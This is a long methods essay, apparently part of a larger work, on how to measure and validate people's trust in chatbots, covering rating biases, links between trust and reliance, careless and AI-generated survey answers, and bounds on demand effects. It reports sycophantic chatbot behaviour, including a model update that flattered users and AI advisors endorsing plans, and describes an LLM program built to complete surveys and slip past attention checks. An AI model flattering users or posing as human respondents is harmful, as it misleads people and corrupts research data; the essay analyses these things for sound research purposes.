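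Some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. Favourable ratings had contributed to the problem and then helped the update pass its tests. The case doesn't isolate the effect of user ratings, because OpenAI had also changed other things, including how the model used its memory of past conversations.

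The question raters answer can also affect what a model learns. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), people favoured a model's original answers when asked only for their immediate preference. They chose a retrained model's answers more often when also asked to consider self-discovery, though not significantly more than half the time. Developers can also score accuracy separately from approval, so that approval can't make up for an error. Naveed and Fain's results suggest that without separate scoring, user ratings would favour the default model over the one that stands by correct answers.

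### Real effect or distortion

Suppose the sleep study's two chatbots give identical advice, but people rate their trust in the empathetic one half a point higher. The kinder wording may have made people more trusting, in which case the higher rating is correct, because trust is an attitude. Or it may have made people rate more generously without trusting the chatbot more, a distortion that would grow as the chatbot became kinder. As with any differential bias, random assignment can't distinguish between these explanations.

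When people rate feelings, the evidence favours a real effect over distortion. After a single conversation, people in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues rated the agreeable chatbot higher than the impartial one for emotional support, but not detectably higher for practical advice. Their three-week study is less clear, because users of the agreeable version also found the conversations more helpful. Seitz's participants rated the empathetic chatbots as warm, but also as less authentic, on the same form. People who were just rewarding kindness would have distinguished less between the two qualities. In the 2026 study of warmth and empathy, ratings mostly did not keep rising between the medium and maximal versions, though they should have if distortion grew steadily with empathy.

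The case that a chatbot's manner distorts ratings is stronger when people rate accuracy or reliability. Students in Nisbett and Wilson's study found the same man's face more or less appealing depending on his manner, without knowing why. Users can't easily check medical or legal advice, so a chatbot's pleasant manner could have even more influence on how reliable the advice seems.

If the higher rating is a distortion, the study can't support the claim that empathy raises trust. Showing that more empathy brings higher ratings wouldn't help, because the distortion would produce the same pattern. If the effect is real, the study can support that claim, but a high trust rating becomes poor evidence that a chatbot deserves trust, since kind sentences raised it without improving the advice. Either way, a developer who wants to show that the empathetic version gives better advice needs someone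 to check the advice itself.

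## Checking the ratings against behaviour

A researcher who doubts a trust rating can look at what the participant does next. But trust and reliance often differ even when everyone answers honestly, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the rating was biased. If people rate the empathetic sleep chatbot half a point higher but follow its advice no more often than people who used the neutral one, the extra half point may be politeness or it may be real trust.

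*The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) collected 25 correlations between people's trust in an automated system and how often they used it or agreed with it. The average was 0.15, so trust accounted for only about 2% of the variation in use. The correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, but those extremes come from groups of 18 and 6 people. In groups of 100 or more, the range was −0.06 to 0.44.

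A change to a system can raise both average trust and average use, even if the correlation across people is low and those who trust the system most aren't the ones who use it most. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, report that making automation more reliable raised both trust and use, though trust ratings rose twice as fast.

### Why trust and reliance differ

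Whether people follow a chatbot's advice depends on their alternatives as well as their trust in it. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) had little faith in AI's competence but relied on it anyway, because they could use it at any time without feeling judged. One called it "terrible at math", and another used it because they were stuck at 2 AM. Reliance also depends on self-confidence. In Patton's own experiments, people used automation more when they trusted it more and themselves less. Someone who trusts the sleep chatbot completely may still ignore its advice about caffeine because she already knows how coffee affects her.

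A rating question may also be broader than the behaviour it is checked against, as when people rate their trust in technology generally but then decide whether to follow one piece of advice. In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) gave 385 people a medical case and asked whether they would seek emergency care, see a doctor within days or wait. Participants then read an AI's advice and chose again. Among the 146 whose first choice differed from the advice, switching to it correlated at 0.35 with trust in that advice, 0.24 with a general trust scale and 0.07 with a general tendency to trust technology.

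This fits the idea that specific questions predict specific acts better, but the confidence intervals around 0.35 and 0.24 overlap a good deal. The new scale also had two advantages. Kopka and colleagues defined trust as willingness to follow the advice, so its questions came close to asking people whether they had followed it. Participants also answered after making their final choice, so those who had switched may have reported more trust to match their choice.

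### When the behaviour is the unreliable part

Researchers often treat behaviour as the standard and blame the questionnaire when the two disagree. Dang, King and Inzlicht (2020), in *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, argue that the fault may lie with the behavioural measure. Questionnaires and tasks that supposedly capture the same quality, such as self-control or empathy, typically correlate at only 0 to 0.20. Random error in either measure lowers the correlation that a researcher can observe:

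*observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of questionnaire × reliability of behaviour)*

Suppose the true correlation between trust and reliance is 0.50, and the trust scale has a reliability of 0.90. A record of whether each person follows a single piece of advice depends heavily on chance, so its reliability might be 0.20. The observed correlation would then be about 0.21. Recording ten similar decisions would raise the reliability to about 0.71 and the observed correlation to about 0.40.

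More data helps with random error, but the design of many tasks also limits their reliability. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of a word's ink, and nearly everyone is slower when the word GREEN is in red ink. Experimenters like such tasks because a group difference stands out when people respond alike. But when people hardly differ, random error makes up most of the variation in their scores, so reliability is low.

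Dang and colleagues adopt the term "reliability paradox" for this. If kind wording led every user of the sleep chatbot to follow exactly one more recommendation out of ten, an experiment would detect the effect easily, but the increase would not show which users trusted the chatbot most. So a behavioural measure can be poor for ranking people but good for comparing two chatbots, provided its reliability is low because people are similar. If the cause is random error, the comparison is less precise too.

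Unreliability probably doesn't explain all of Patton's result. If the true correlation were 0.50 and the trust scale were as reliable as the one above, the behavioural measure's reliability would have to be just 0.10 to produce a correlation of 0.15, which is very low for a measure that adds up many decisions. Dang and colleagues also acknowledge that some reliable tasks correlate weakly with questionnaires. Their other explanation is that tasks and questionnaires measure different things. A task records how someone performs in one unusual situation, often while trying hard, while a questionnaire asks what the person is usually like.

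Questionnaires sometimes work better than behavioural measures. In the schools studied in *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students*, questionnaires predicted relevant outcomes better than a behavioural task did. The teachers' questionnaire, which researchers had expected to do worst, had the highest correlations. *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* also cites a large preregistered study in which people's scores on behavioural measures of impulsivity were less stable over time than their questionnaire scores.

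### Measures of reliance

When the advice is a number, researchers often calculate the weight of advice, which is how far a person's estimate moves towards it:

*weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)*

Someone who plans to spend 9 hours in bed, hears the chatbot recommend 7 and settles on 8.5 has moved a quarter of the way towards the advice, so the weight is 0.25. The weight is undefined if the first estimate equals the advice, and when the two are close, a small change can produce a large weight. With the same advice, a person who starts at 7.5 hours and ends at 6.5 gets a weight of 2.

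Other measures suit other kinds of conversation. Each of them can change for reasons unrelated to trust.

| Measure | Example | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | A plan moves from 9 hours to 8.5 after advice of 7 | How sure the person was at the start |
| Agreement with wrong answers | A user accepts two of three false claims about melatonin | What the user would have guessed without help |
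| Rate of checking | A user looks up two of ten claims | How easy checking is, and who is watching |
| Amount disclosed | A user mentions a divorce and a panic attack | How many personal questions the chatbot asks |
| Return visits | A user opens the chatbot on three of the next seven nights | Reminders, payment and whether the insomnia persists |

Return visits are especially awkward for a sleep chatbot, because a user whose insomnia has gone has no reason to come back.

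People can rely on a chatbot too much or too little. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that separated over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) from under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). If a chatbot makes ten claims and two are false, a user who rejects only those two relies on it appropriately, even though a user who accepts all ten agrees with it more. They conclude that trust measures don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) similarly finds that an individual's trust score, whether high or low, doesn't establish good judgement.

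Researchers can't solve this problem by asking people how much they relied on the system. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* compared students' perceived and actual reliance. Students with more accurate perceptions tended to accept incorrect advice less often (a correlation of −0.44). This correlation is partly built into the calculation, because actual reliance contributes to both numbers. Even so, self-reports may be least accurate for heavy users, the people researchers studying over-reliance most need to identify.

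### Trust scores and reliance on AI

Recent studies of AI advice mostly find somewhat higher correlations than Patton's average. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, trust explained 5.8% of the variation in how much weight dermatologists gave to an AI's advice, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.24. More trusting dermatologists were more likely to accept correct advice, but less likely to keep their own correct judgement when the advice was wrong.

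*The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task* found no significant correlation between people's trust in AI and how much the ChatGPT label changed their acceptance of an answer. The reported statistics imply a sample of about 100, and a study of that size would often miss a true correlation of 0.20. The label's effect was measured as the difference between two acceptance rates, and the difference between two noisy scores is usually less reliable than either score.

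| Study | People | Trust measure | Behaviour | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patton | 25 results, 6 to 360 people each | Various trust ratings | Using or agreeing with automation | 0.15 on average |
| Kopka and colleagues | 146 | Trust in this advice | Switching to the AI's advice | 0.35 |
| Kopka and colleagues | 146 | General trust scale | Switching to the AI's advice | 0.24 |
| *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* | 224 | Trust in the system | Weight of advice | 0.24 |
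| *The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task* | About 100 | Trust in AI | Effect of the ChatGPT label on acceptance | None detected |

Ratings correlate more strongly with behaviour when people report that behaviour themselves. In *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), trust scores correlated at 0.44 with how often people said they used generative AI. Part of that correlation may arise because people gave both answers in the same questionnaire. But frequency of use also reflects weeks of decisions, so it may be a more reliable measure than one choice in an experiment. Frequent use could also build trust.

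Experiments can also change ratings without changing behaviour. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed it with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant and some decided without advice. Participants rated the AI advisor far more trustworthy than the human one (d = 0.92), but average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. None of the differences in donations was significant.

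The trust may still have been sincere. When advisors named a sum, the AI suggested £36.70 on average and the human advisors suggested £35.90. The AI also endorsed people's existing plans in 87% of conversations, while human advisors did so in 47%. Someone who trusts an advisor that says "go ahead with your plan" will do what they had planned anyway. A fairer test would compare the weight of advice among people whose advisor suggested a sum different from their own.

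### Warmth, agreement and checking

*The Decision to Verify* is the most relevant study for the sleep chatbot, because it randomly assigned 199 people to a warm or a neutral chatbot and recorded what they did. Each person answered six factual questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant diversity. The chatbot showed its answer straight away and was wrong half the time. The warm version added emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" to the same content. Participants could search the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

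On average, people rated the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78. They also agreed more often with the warm chatbot's wrong answers (p = .030). Warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreement, with a 95% confidence interval from just over 1 to almost 4 times. If the odds doubled, a person with an even chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance with the warm one.

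That result is suggestive, but the evidence is weak. Warmth had no clear effect on how often people got these questions right. The estimate for correct answers was almost as large (p = .057), so warmth may have made people more agreeable in general. The analysis also adjusted for trust, confidence and the number of pages visited, all of which the chatbot's manner could have changed. This makes the estimate harder to interpret than a simple difference between the two randomly assigned groups.

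The study didn't detect an effect of warmth on checking, but it couldn't rule out a large one. For visits to ordinary websites, the confidence interval ranges from a 90% reduction in the odds to a tripling. People's habits varied widely, with 82 of the 199 visiting such websites for all six questions and 63 for none.

Stated trust predicted behaviour quite well here. More trusting participants checked less and agreed more with wrong answers. They were also more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out overall. However, participants rated their trust after the task, so agreeing with the chatbot six times may have led some of them to report more trust.

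Oleksa (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot*, measured the weight of advice in four moral dilemmas and found no detectable difference between warm, neutral and "let's work this out together" styles. But the 108 participants noticed little difference in manner between the styles, so the experiment hardly tested warmth. People who were unsure of their first answer followed the warm chatbot more than the neutral one, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis and needs a new study to confirm it.

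### Checking ratings of sociality

Researchers can check ratings of trust against whether people follow a chatbot's advice, but they have no comparable behaviour for perceived sociality. People thank a chatbot out of habit, and they may feel close to one without typing anything affectionate. Researchers can still look for other evidence consistent with the ratings.

One way to check the ratings is to look at what users mention without prompting. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes. On rating scales, 78% placed it on the empathetic side and 75% on the conscious side. When an open question asked what had made it seem human or not, only 5.5% mentioned empathy and fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Participants instead wrote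 about the flow of the conversation, response speed and whether the chatbot understood their point of view.

The scale may have suggested these qualities to people, but the gap doesn't prove that it did. A user can find a chatbot empathetic and still cite its quick replies as the reason it seemed human or mechanical. The consciousness ratings are more doubtful, because consciousness would surely be remarkable in a machine, yet so few people mentioned it.

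Researchers can also check ratings against conversation logs. In a second experiment with 2,400 people, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues compared more and less humanlike versions of a chatbot. People rated the most humanlike version 0.39 points higher for human likeness on a 5-point scale and sent it more messages. Across all six countries combined, they didn't show more trust in a game played for real money. The extra messages are weaker evidence of a social bond than they seem, because the researchers had instructed the most humanlike version to ask follow-up questions, which invite replies.

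Outside raters can judge transcripts without having enjoyed the conversation or wanting to be polite. Maier and colleagues had a language model code every conversation. A research assistant independently coded 10% of them, and the team dropped five features on which the model and the research assistant agreed too little. The coding showed that AI advisors endorsed people's plans more often than human advisors did. Participants had also rated AI advice as more sycophantic (d = 0.63), so here the coding supports their ratings.

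But 10% was only about 29 conversations, too few to measure agreement precisely. Outside raters can also be swayed by kind wording, and a language model may rate text more highly when it resembles its own. Above all, outside raters can judge whether a reply was kind, but not whether the user felt cared for. If raters see no difference between two chatbots and users report a large one, the researcher should check the introduction, the questionnaire and the users' expectations before attributing the gap to politeness.

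### Ratings over several weeks

A first rating partly reflects the novelty of the experience. Over three weeks, liking for a chatbot faded in the study that Heyselaar cites, but the feeling of being understood grew in the one by Ibrahim and colleagues. A single session therefore can't show whether the empathetic version's advantage will last. The advantage stays the same if both versions' ratings fall by half a point, but if the empathetic version's lead shrinks from 0.5 points to 0.1, most of that lead came from first impressions.

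People who dislike a chatbot tend to stop using it, which can hide a fall in ratings. Suppose 100 people give an average rating of 5.0 on the first day, and the 60 who remain after three weeks give an average of 5.2. The average has risen, but if those 60 people averaged 5.6 on the first day, their ratings have fallen. Researchers should compare each person's later rating with their first, report how many people left each group, and ask those who left for a final rating. Asking a random group only at the end would show whether repeated questions changed the answers.

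### Demand effects on behaviour

Participants can change what they do as well as what they say, as Orne's volunteers did when they kept doing sums for hours. In *The Decision to Verify*, participants installed a tracker that showed them which pages it had recorded, and a "Web Search" button appeared below every answer. Some probably checked more answers than they would have at home. As with ratings, this extra checking cancels out when the groups are compared only if it was equal in both groups and both still had room to check more.

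Opening another web page takes almost no effort, so checking may be easier to influence than the sharing of real money that Woodley and colleagues studied. A record of what people do weeks later, kept with their consent but without reminders, is probably the least affected, because few will still be thinking about the researcher.

### Which claims need a behavioural measure

Ratings are the right evidence for claims about impressions, such as "people found the empathetic version warmer" or "people said they trusted it more". These claims don't need a behavioural test, because no behaviour reveals impressions more directly. Studies still need to guard against the biases that affect answers, and an outside check of the transcripts helps if the claim is about how the chatbot behaved.

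To claim that empathy makes people follow advice, check it less, reveal more or keep coming back, researchers need a record of those acts. Intentions aren't enough, since a user can sincerely plan to put the phone away at ten and still be using it at midnight. To claim over-reliance, researchers also need to know which advice was wrong.

A test of behaviour usually needs a larger sample than a test of ratings. If the sleep chatbot's empathy affected reliance half as strongly as it affected trust (d = 0.20 instead of 0.40), the researcher would need about 400 people per version instead of 100. A study of 200 people that found higher trust but no change in behaviour would therefore be weak evidence that the trust had no practical effect.

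## Analysing a study: a worked example

The invented sleep study reported a d of 0.40 from 200 people, but online data are rarely that clean. Suppose 220 people took part, 110 with each version of the chatbot, and ten in each group answered the trust questions at random. Before drawing conclusions about empathy, the researcher has to find those 20 people, check for answers that weren't written by a person, and estimate how much of the remaining difference between the groups could be a demand effect.

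### Careless answers

Random clicking has nothing to do with the chatbot's style, so it dilutes the difference between the groups:

*observed gap = share of attentive participants × gap among attentive participants*

If 10 of the 110 people in each group answer at random, the gap falls from 0.50 to 0.45 points and d falls from 0.40 to about 0.36. Unlike attenuation, random answering shrinks the gap itself. The spread of scores barely changes because the average of six random answers is usually near the middle of the scale.

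People who agree with everything shrink the gap in the same way, if both groups have the same number of them. If 15 people in the empathetic group and five in the neutral group mark 7 for every item, and everyone else averages 4.7, the study will show a gap of 0.2 points even though there is no real difference. The numbers could be this uneven if the empathetic version were so wordy that more people stopped reading.

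Respondents who agree with every question also distort claims about levels, such as how many people do something. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, a 2020 survey suggested that Americans were drinking bleach to prevent COVID-19, but attempts to repeat it revealed serious problems with the data. Leib Litman, who worked on one of those attempts and co-founded the recruitment company CloudResearch, found that many apparent bots were people who took surveys for money and read little English. When shown pictures of objects such as an eggplant, 96% of the problematic respondents gave the Indian English name.

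To find careless participants, the researcher can ask whether they have eaten at a restaurant that doesn't exist, or tell them to mark a particular number. Reversed items also help, since someone who strongly agrees both that the chatbot is reliable and that it is deceptive probably wasn't reading. The psychologist Justin Sulik told the Association for Psychological Science that 5% to 10% of online data are likely to be junk, depending on the platform. He also said that a momentary lapse doesn't make someone's other answers poor, so it seems sensible to remove people who fail two checks and keep those who fail one.

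The checks should come before the conversation, so that the chatbot can't affect who fails them. The researcher should also write down the rules for removing people before seeing any ratings, then report how many they removed from each group and what the gap was with everyone included.

### Answers written by AI

Attention checks depend on careful, coherent answers coming from careful people. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* argues that this is no longer safe to assume. A participant may paste a question into a chatbot and submit the reply, or a program may complete the whole survey. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) also distinguish a program that fills in a survey after someone gives it the link from one that joins a recruitment platform and takes part on its own.

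Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that fills in surveys using OpenAI's o4-mini model. For each respondent, the model received an invented age, income, education and home state, along with a record of its earlier answers. The program failed 10 of 6,000 attention checks and declined nearly all the tasks meant to expose a machine, such as writing computer code that few people could write. Completing a survey cost about five cents, and a standard survey pays about $1.50.

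Unlike random answers, which hide effects, answers like these can create them. Westwood ran the program through the nuclear weapons experiment that Mummolo and Peterson had repeated with people, and it named the hypothesis correctly in more than 84% of trials. When the target wasn't a democracy, support for a strike was about 9 percentage points higher among Mummolo and Peterson's participants and about 34 points higher among the AI respondents. In a welfare experiment, the AI respondents exaggerated the effect by only 3 points. The model may also have learned about these well-known experiments in training, so neither figure shows what would happen in a new chatbot study.

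The table shows how 20 such programs could affect the sleep study's results if ten landed in each group and they rated trust 2.5 points higher for the empathetic version, a deliberately extreme difference.

| Participants | Gap if people's trust differs by 0.5 | Gap if people's trust doesn't differ |
|---|---|---|
| 200 attentive people | 0.50 | 0 |
| 180 attentive people, 20 who answer at random | 0.45 | 0 |
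| 180 attentive people, 20 AI programs | 0.70 | 0.25 |

Researchers disagree about how many bots take part in real studies. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study of 5,200 respondents from ten platforms, flagged 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk as automated, and at most 1% on the other platforms. The flagged responses looked more like old scripted bots than language models, so they would mostly add noise. Differences in quality between human participants on different kinds of platform mattered several times more than the bots did.

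Prolific funded that study and built the detector it used, which correctly sorted 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports Westwood's objection that outsiders can't check the tool. The AI surveys also came from only five systems, and a program built to avoid detection might be harder to catch.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* gives higher figures. Between 6% and 41% of participants failed its AI-detection tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. If the tests detect every program and people at home fail as rarely as people in person, about 4% of participants on the platform with the lowest failure rate were programs. The true share could be lower, because people at home are probably more distracted and some use AI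 themselves.

Rothschild and colleagues argue that passing one survey is much easier than keeping up an account on a platform that watches for suspicious behaviour. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but their point is fair. Westwood's main results don't address it, since the program mostly generated answers without entering them into a live survey.

On the better survey platforms, people who get help from AI are probably more common than bots. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same short survey on two platforms and flagged participants who repeatedly pasted in text or admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. Flagged participants answered six of nine multiple-choice opinion questions differently from the others. However, 41 of the 46 people flagged came from Mechanical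 Turk, so the difference in answers may largely be a difference between platforms.

### Detecting AI-written answers

Detecting AI from the text alone doesn't work well enough to justify deleting people's data. In an early test, human judges correctly identified whether a person or an AI had written an answer 76% of the time. Xu and Malkin note that the researchers who ran the test found automatic detectors completely unusable. Suppose AI wrote the answers for 10 of the 200 participants in the sleep study. Judges who were right 76% of the time about both kinds of answer would catch about eight of the 10, but would also wrongly accuse about 46 of the 190 people who wrote their own.

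Looking at all of a participant's answers together makes AI-written responses somewhat easier to detect. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) had AI programs imitate real respondents to three older surveys. Given one imitation and one real respondent, the best existing detectors would rate the imitation as more suspicious about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wang and colleagues raised this to 75% by checking for four patterns: the programs wrote answers of similar length, avoided very short ones, stayed close to the question and rarely skipped optional questions.

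Even so, with the threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of people, the method detected only 28% of the programs. At those rates, it would detect about three of the ten programs in the sleep study and wrongly flag nine or ten people. The method also needs answers to several open-ended questions, but the sleep questionnaire has only rating scales. The messages that participants send to the chatbot might work instead, though Wang and colleagues tested only survey answers.

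A record of typing and pasting is more useful against people who copy from a chatbot. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* describes a tool that keeps such a record and was used with 928 people on Prolific. With participants' consent, the sleep study could record when someone pastes a long message into the conversation. This wouldn't catch a program like Westwood's, which can type one key at a time and make plausible mistakes.

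Asking people whether they used AI is easy but catches few of those who hide it. All 150 of Xu and Malkin's Prolific participants denied using AI, including five whose pasting suggested otherwise. When the instructions asked people not to use AI, the number flagged on Prolific fell from four in 50 to none, which could be due to chance. With copy and paste blocked on Mechanical Turk, about 29% of participants gave poor answers, such as "yes" to an open question, and at least 27% still seemed to use AI.

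For the sleep study, choosing a well-monitored platform probably matters more than using any detector. The researcher can then ask people not to use AI, record pasting, and report the gap with and without the flagged participants. If leaving out six people changes the gap from 0.50 to 0.47, pasted AI-written answers explain little of it.

### Bounding the demand effect

Suppose the checks remove the 20 careless participants and leave the original 200, with a gap of 0.5 points and a d of 0.40. Some of that gap could still come from people who guessed the hypothesis. De Quidt and colleagues developed a way to measure how much difference this could make, in which researchers add a cue about the hypothesis and see how far answers move.

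In the sleep study, the researcher would randomly give some users of each chatbot a sentence such as "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will rate the chatbot higher than they normally would." Others would read the same sentence with "lower". Neither version is a lie, because the researcher does expect each sentence to push ratings in that direction. The four group means then give a lowest and a highest plausible gap:

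*lowest gap = empathetic version with "lower" − neutral version with "higher"*

*highest gap = empathetic version with "higher" − neutral version with "lower"*

De Quidt and colleagues tried this with about 19,000 people online, in 11 tasks such as dividing money with a stranger. The answers of people given the "higher" and "lower" versions differed by 0.13 standard deviations on average. A stronger version told people they would "do us a favor" by choosing a higher or lower number, and the difference rose to 0.6. People responded about equally whether or not real money was at stake, which makes the figures somewhat more relevant to ratings.

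The next table applies those averages to the sleep study. It assumes that the two sentences move ratings equally far in opposite directions.

| Sentence | Empathetic, "lower" | Empathetic, "higher" | Neutral, "lower" | Neutral, "higher" | Gap in points | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5.12 | 5.28 | 4.62 | 4.78 | 0.34 to 0.66 | 0.27 to 0.53 |
| Strong | 4.83 | 5.58 | 4.33 | 5.08 | −0.25 to 1.25 | −0.20 to 1.00 |

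With the weak sentence, empathy still raises trust at the lower bound. With the strong one, the effect could be anywhere from slightly negative to very large and positive. De Quidt and colleagues consider the weak sentence sufficient for most studies, since openly stating what the researcher expects probably tells people more than hints in the design do. That seems right for an online study of a sleep chatbot. It is less clear if the chatbot's developer sits in the room, and the strong sentence would be a safer test in that case.

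Larger effects can remain even with the strong sentences. In one experiment, people alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes, either for a small payment per point or for no extra money. Payment raised effort by at least 0.67 standard deviations with the weak sentences and by at least 0.23 with the strong ones.

The method assumes that the added sentence influences people at least as much as the study's hidden cues, and that people mostly do what it asks. De Quidt and colleagues tested the second assumption by having people make the same choice before and after reading a strong request. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% didn't move and 5% moved in the opposite direction. That last share could be higher in a study of devoted chatbot users.

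The bounds also have sampling error, which the table leaves out. If the researcher split 200 people into four groups of 50, the 95% confidence interval around the weak lower bound of 0.27 would run from about −0.1 to 0.7. The researcher would need about 215 people in each of the two groups that produce the lower bound to show reliably that it is above zero. A cheaper option is to repeat the trust questions at the end of the study with one of the sentences added. De Quidt and colleagues got similar results this way, but people who remember their first ratings may stick to them, which would make the bounds too narrow.

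A researcher who didn't include these sentences can still do a crude check using the average in *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*. Subtracting that average, 0.21, from 0.40 leaves 0.19, and subtracting the ends of the prediction interval instead gives a range from −0.49 to 0.86. This shows how fragile the result might be, but 0.19 is not a corrected estimate, because the 0.21 comes from studies that told people the hypothesis, and the sleep study didn't. The 0.21 is also a shift in answers, which would cancel out if both groups shared it.

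If the researcher did run the four groups and got the weak figures in the table, they could defensibly claim that people who used the empathetic version rated their trust about 0.5 points higher, and that about 0.3 points of that difference would remain even if the demand effect were as strong as the effect of openly stating the researcher's expectations. The report should give confidence intervals for both numbers and name the platform.

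### Crossing the chatbot's style with who asks

The developer might also want to know whether the empathetic version gains more when the chatbot itself asks for the rating. The evidence on politeness suggests a small effect at most for typed questions. The natural design for testing this has four groups, or cells, because each version's users give their ratings either to the chatbot or on a separate form. The result of interest is a difference between two differences:

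*extra gain = style effect when the chatbot asks − style effect on the form*

If empathy raises trust by 0.60 standard deviations when the chatbot asks and by 0.40 on the form, the extra gain is 0.20. Detecting it takes far more people than detecting the style effect alone. For a comparison of two groups, the usual formula is:

*people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²*

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of passing it if the effect is real. Detecting a d of 0.40 takes 98 people per group, or 196 in all. The extra gain is half as large, so detecting it takes four times as many people per group. It also depends on four noisy means instead of two, which doubles that number. The study needs about 784 people in each of its four groups, or some 3,140 in all.

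If this study had only 50 people in each cell (200 in total), the 95% confidence interval around the extra gain would extend about 0.55 in each direction. A result of zero would then be compatible with a politeness effect larger than the style effect, so a finding of "no interaction" would be very little evidence about who should ask the questions.

Most researchers can avoid the expense by collecting everyone's ratings on a separate form. The larger study makes sense for a company that already collects millions of ratings inside its chatbot and needs to know whether they favour the friendlier version. It can assign users at random for little more than the cost of building the form.

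Careless participants also increase the sample size needed. If about one in 11 people answer at random, as in the raw sleep data, the researcher would need to recruit about 108 per group to have 98 left after excluding them. Keeping them in would lower d to 0.36, and the study would need about 118 per group.

### A checklist for published studies

A "no" in this table matters more when the reported effect is small, since a modest bias could then account for all of it.

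| Question | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Could participants answer the trust items without just repeating the chatbot's script? | The questionnaire measures the manipulation again and calls it trust |
| Did both groups read the same introduction? | Different expectations pass for an effect of the chatbot |
| Did both versions give the same advice and agree with users equally often? | Agreement or better advice passes for empathy |
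| Did a separate form collect the ratings? | People are kinder to the chatbot than they would be elsewhere |
| Did the researchers fix the exclusion rules in advance and report removals by group? | Uneven removals create or hide a difference |
| Do they name the platform and say how they looked for AI-written answers? | Programs or pasted answers push the result towards the hypothesis |
| Did they measure how far a stated expectation moves the ratings, or at least how many people in each group guessed the purpose? | A demand effect passes for a real one |
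| Was the sample large enough for each comparison, including differences between differences? | A study too small to find an effect reports that there is none |
| Does any claim about behaviour rest on a record of behaviour? | Stated trust passes for reliance |
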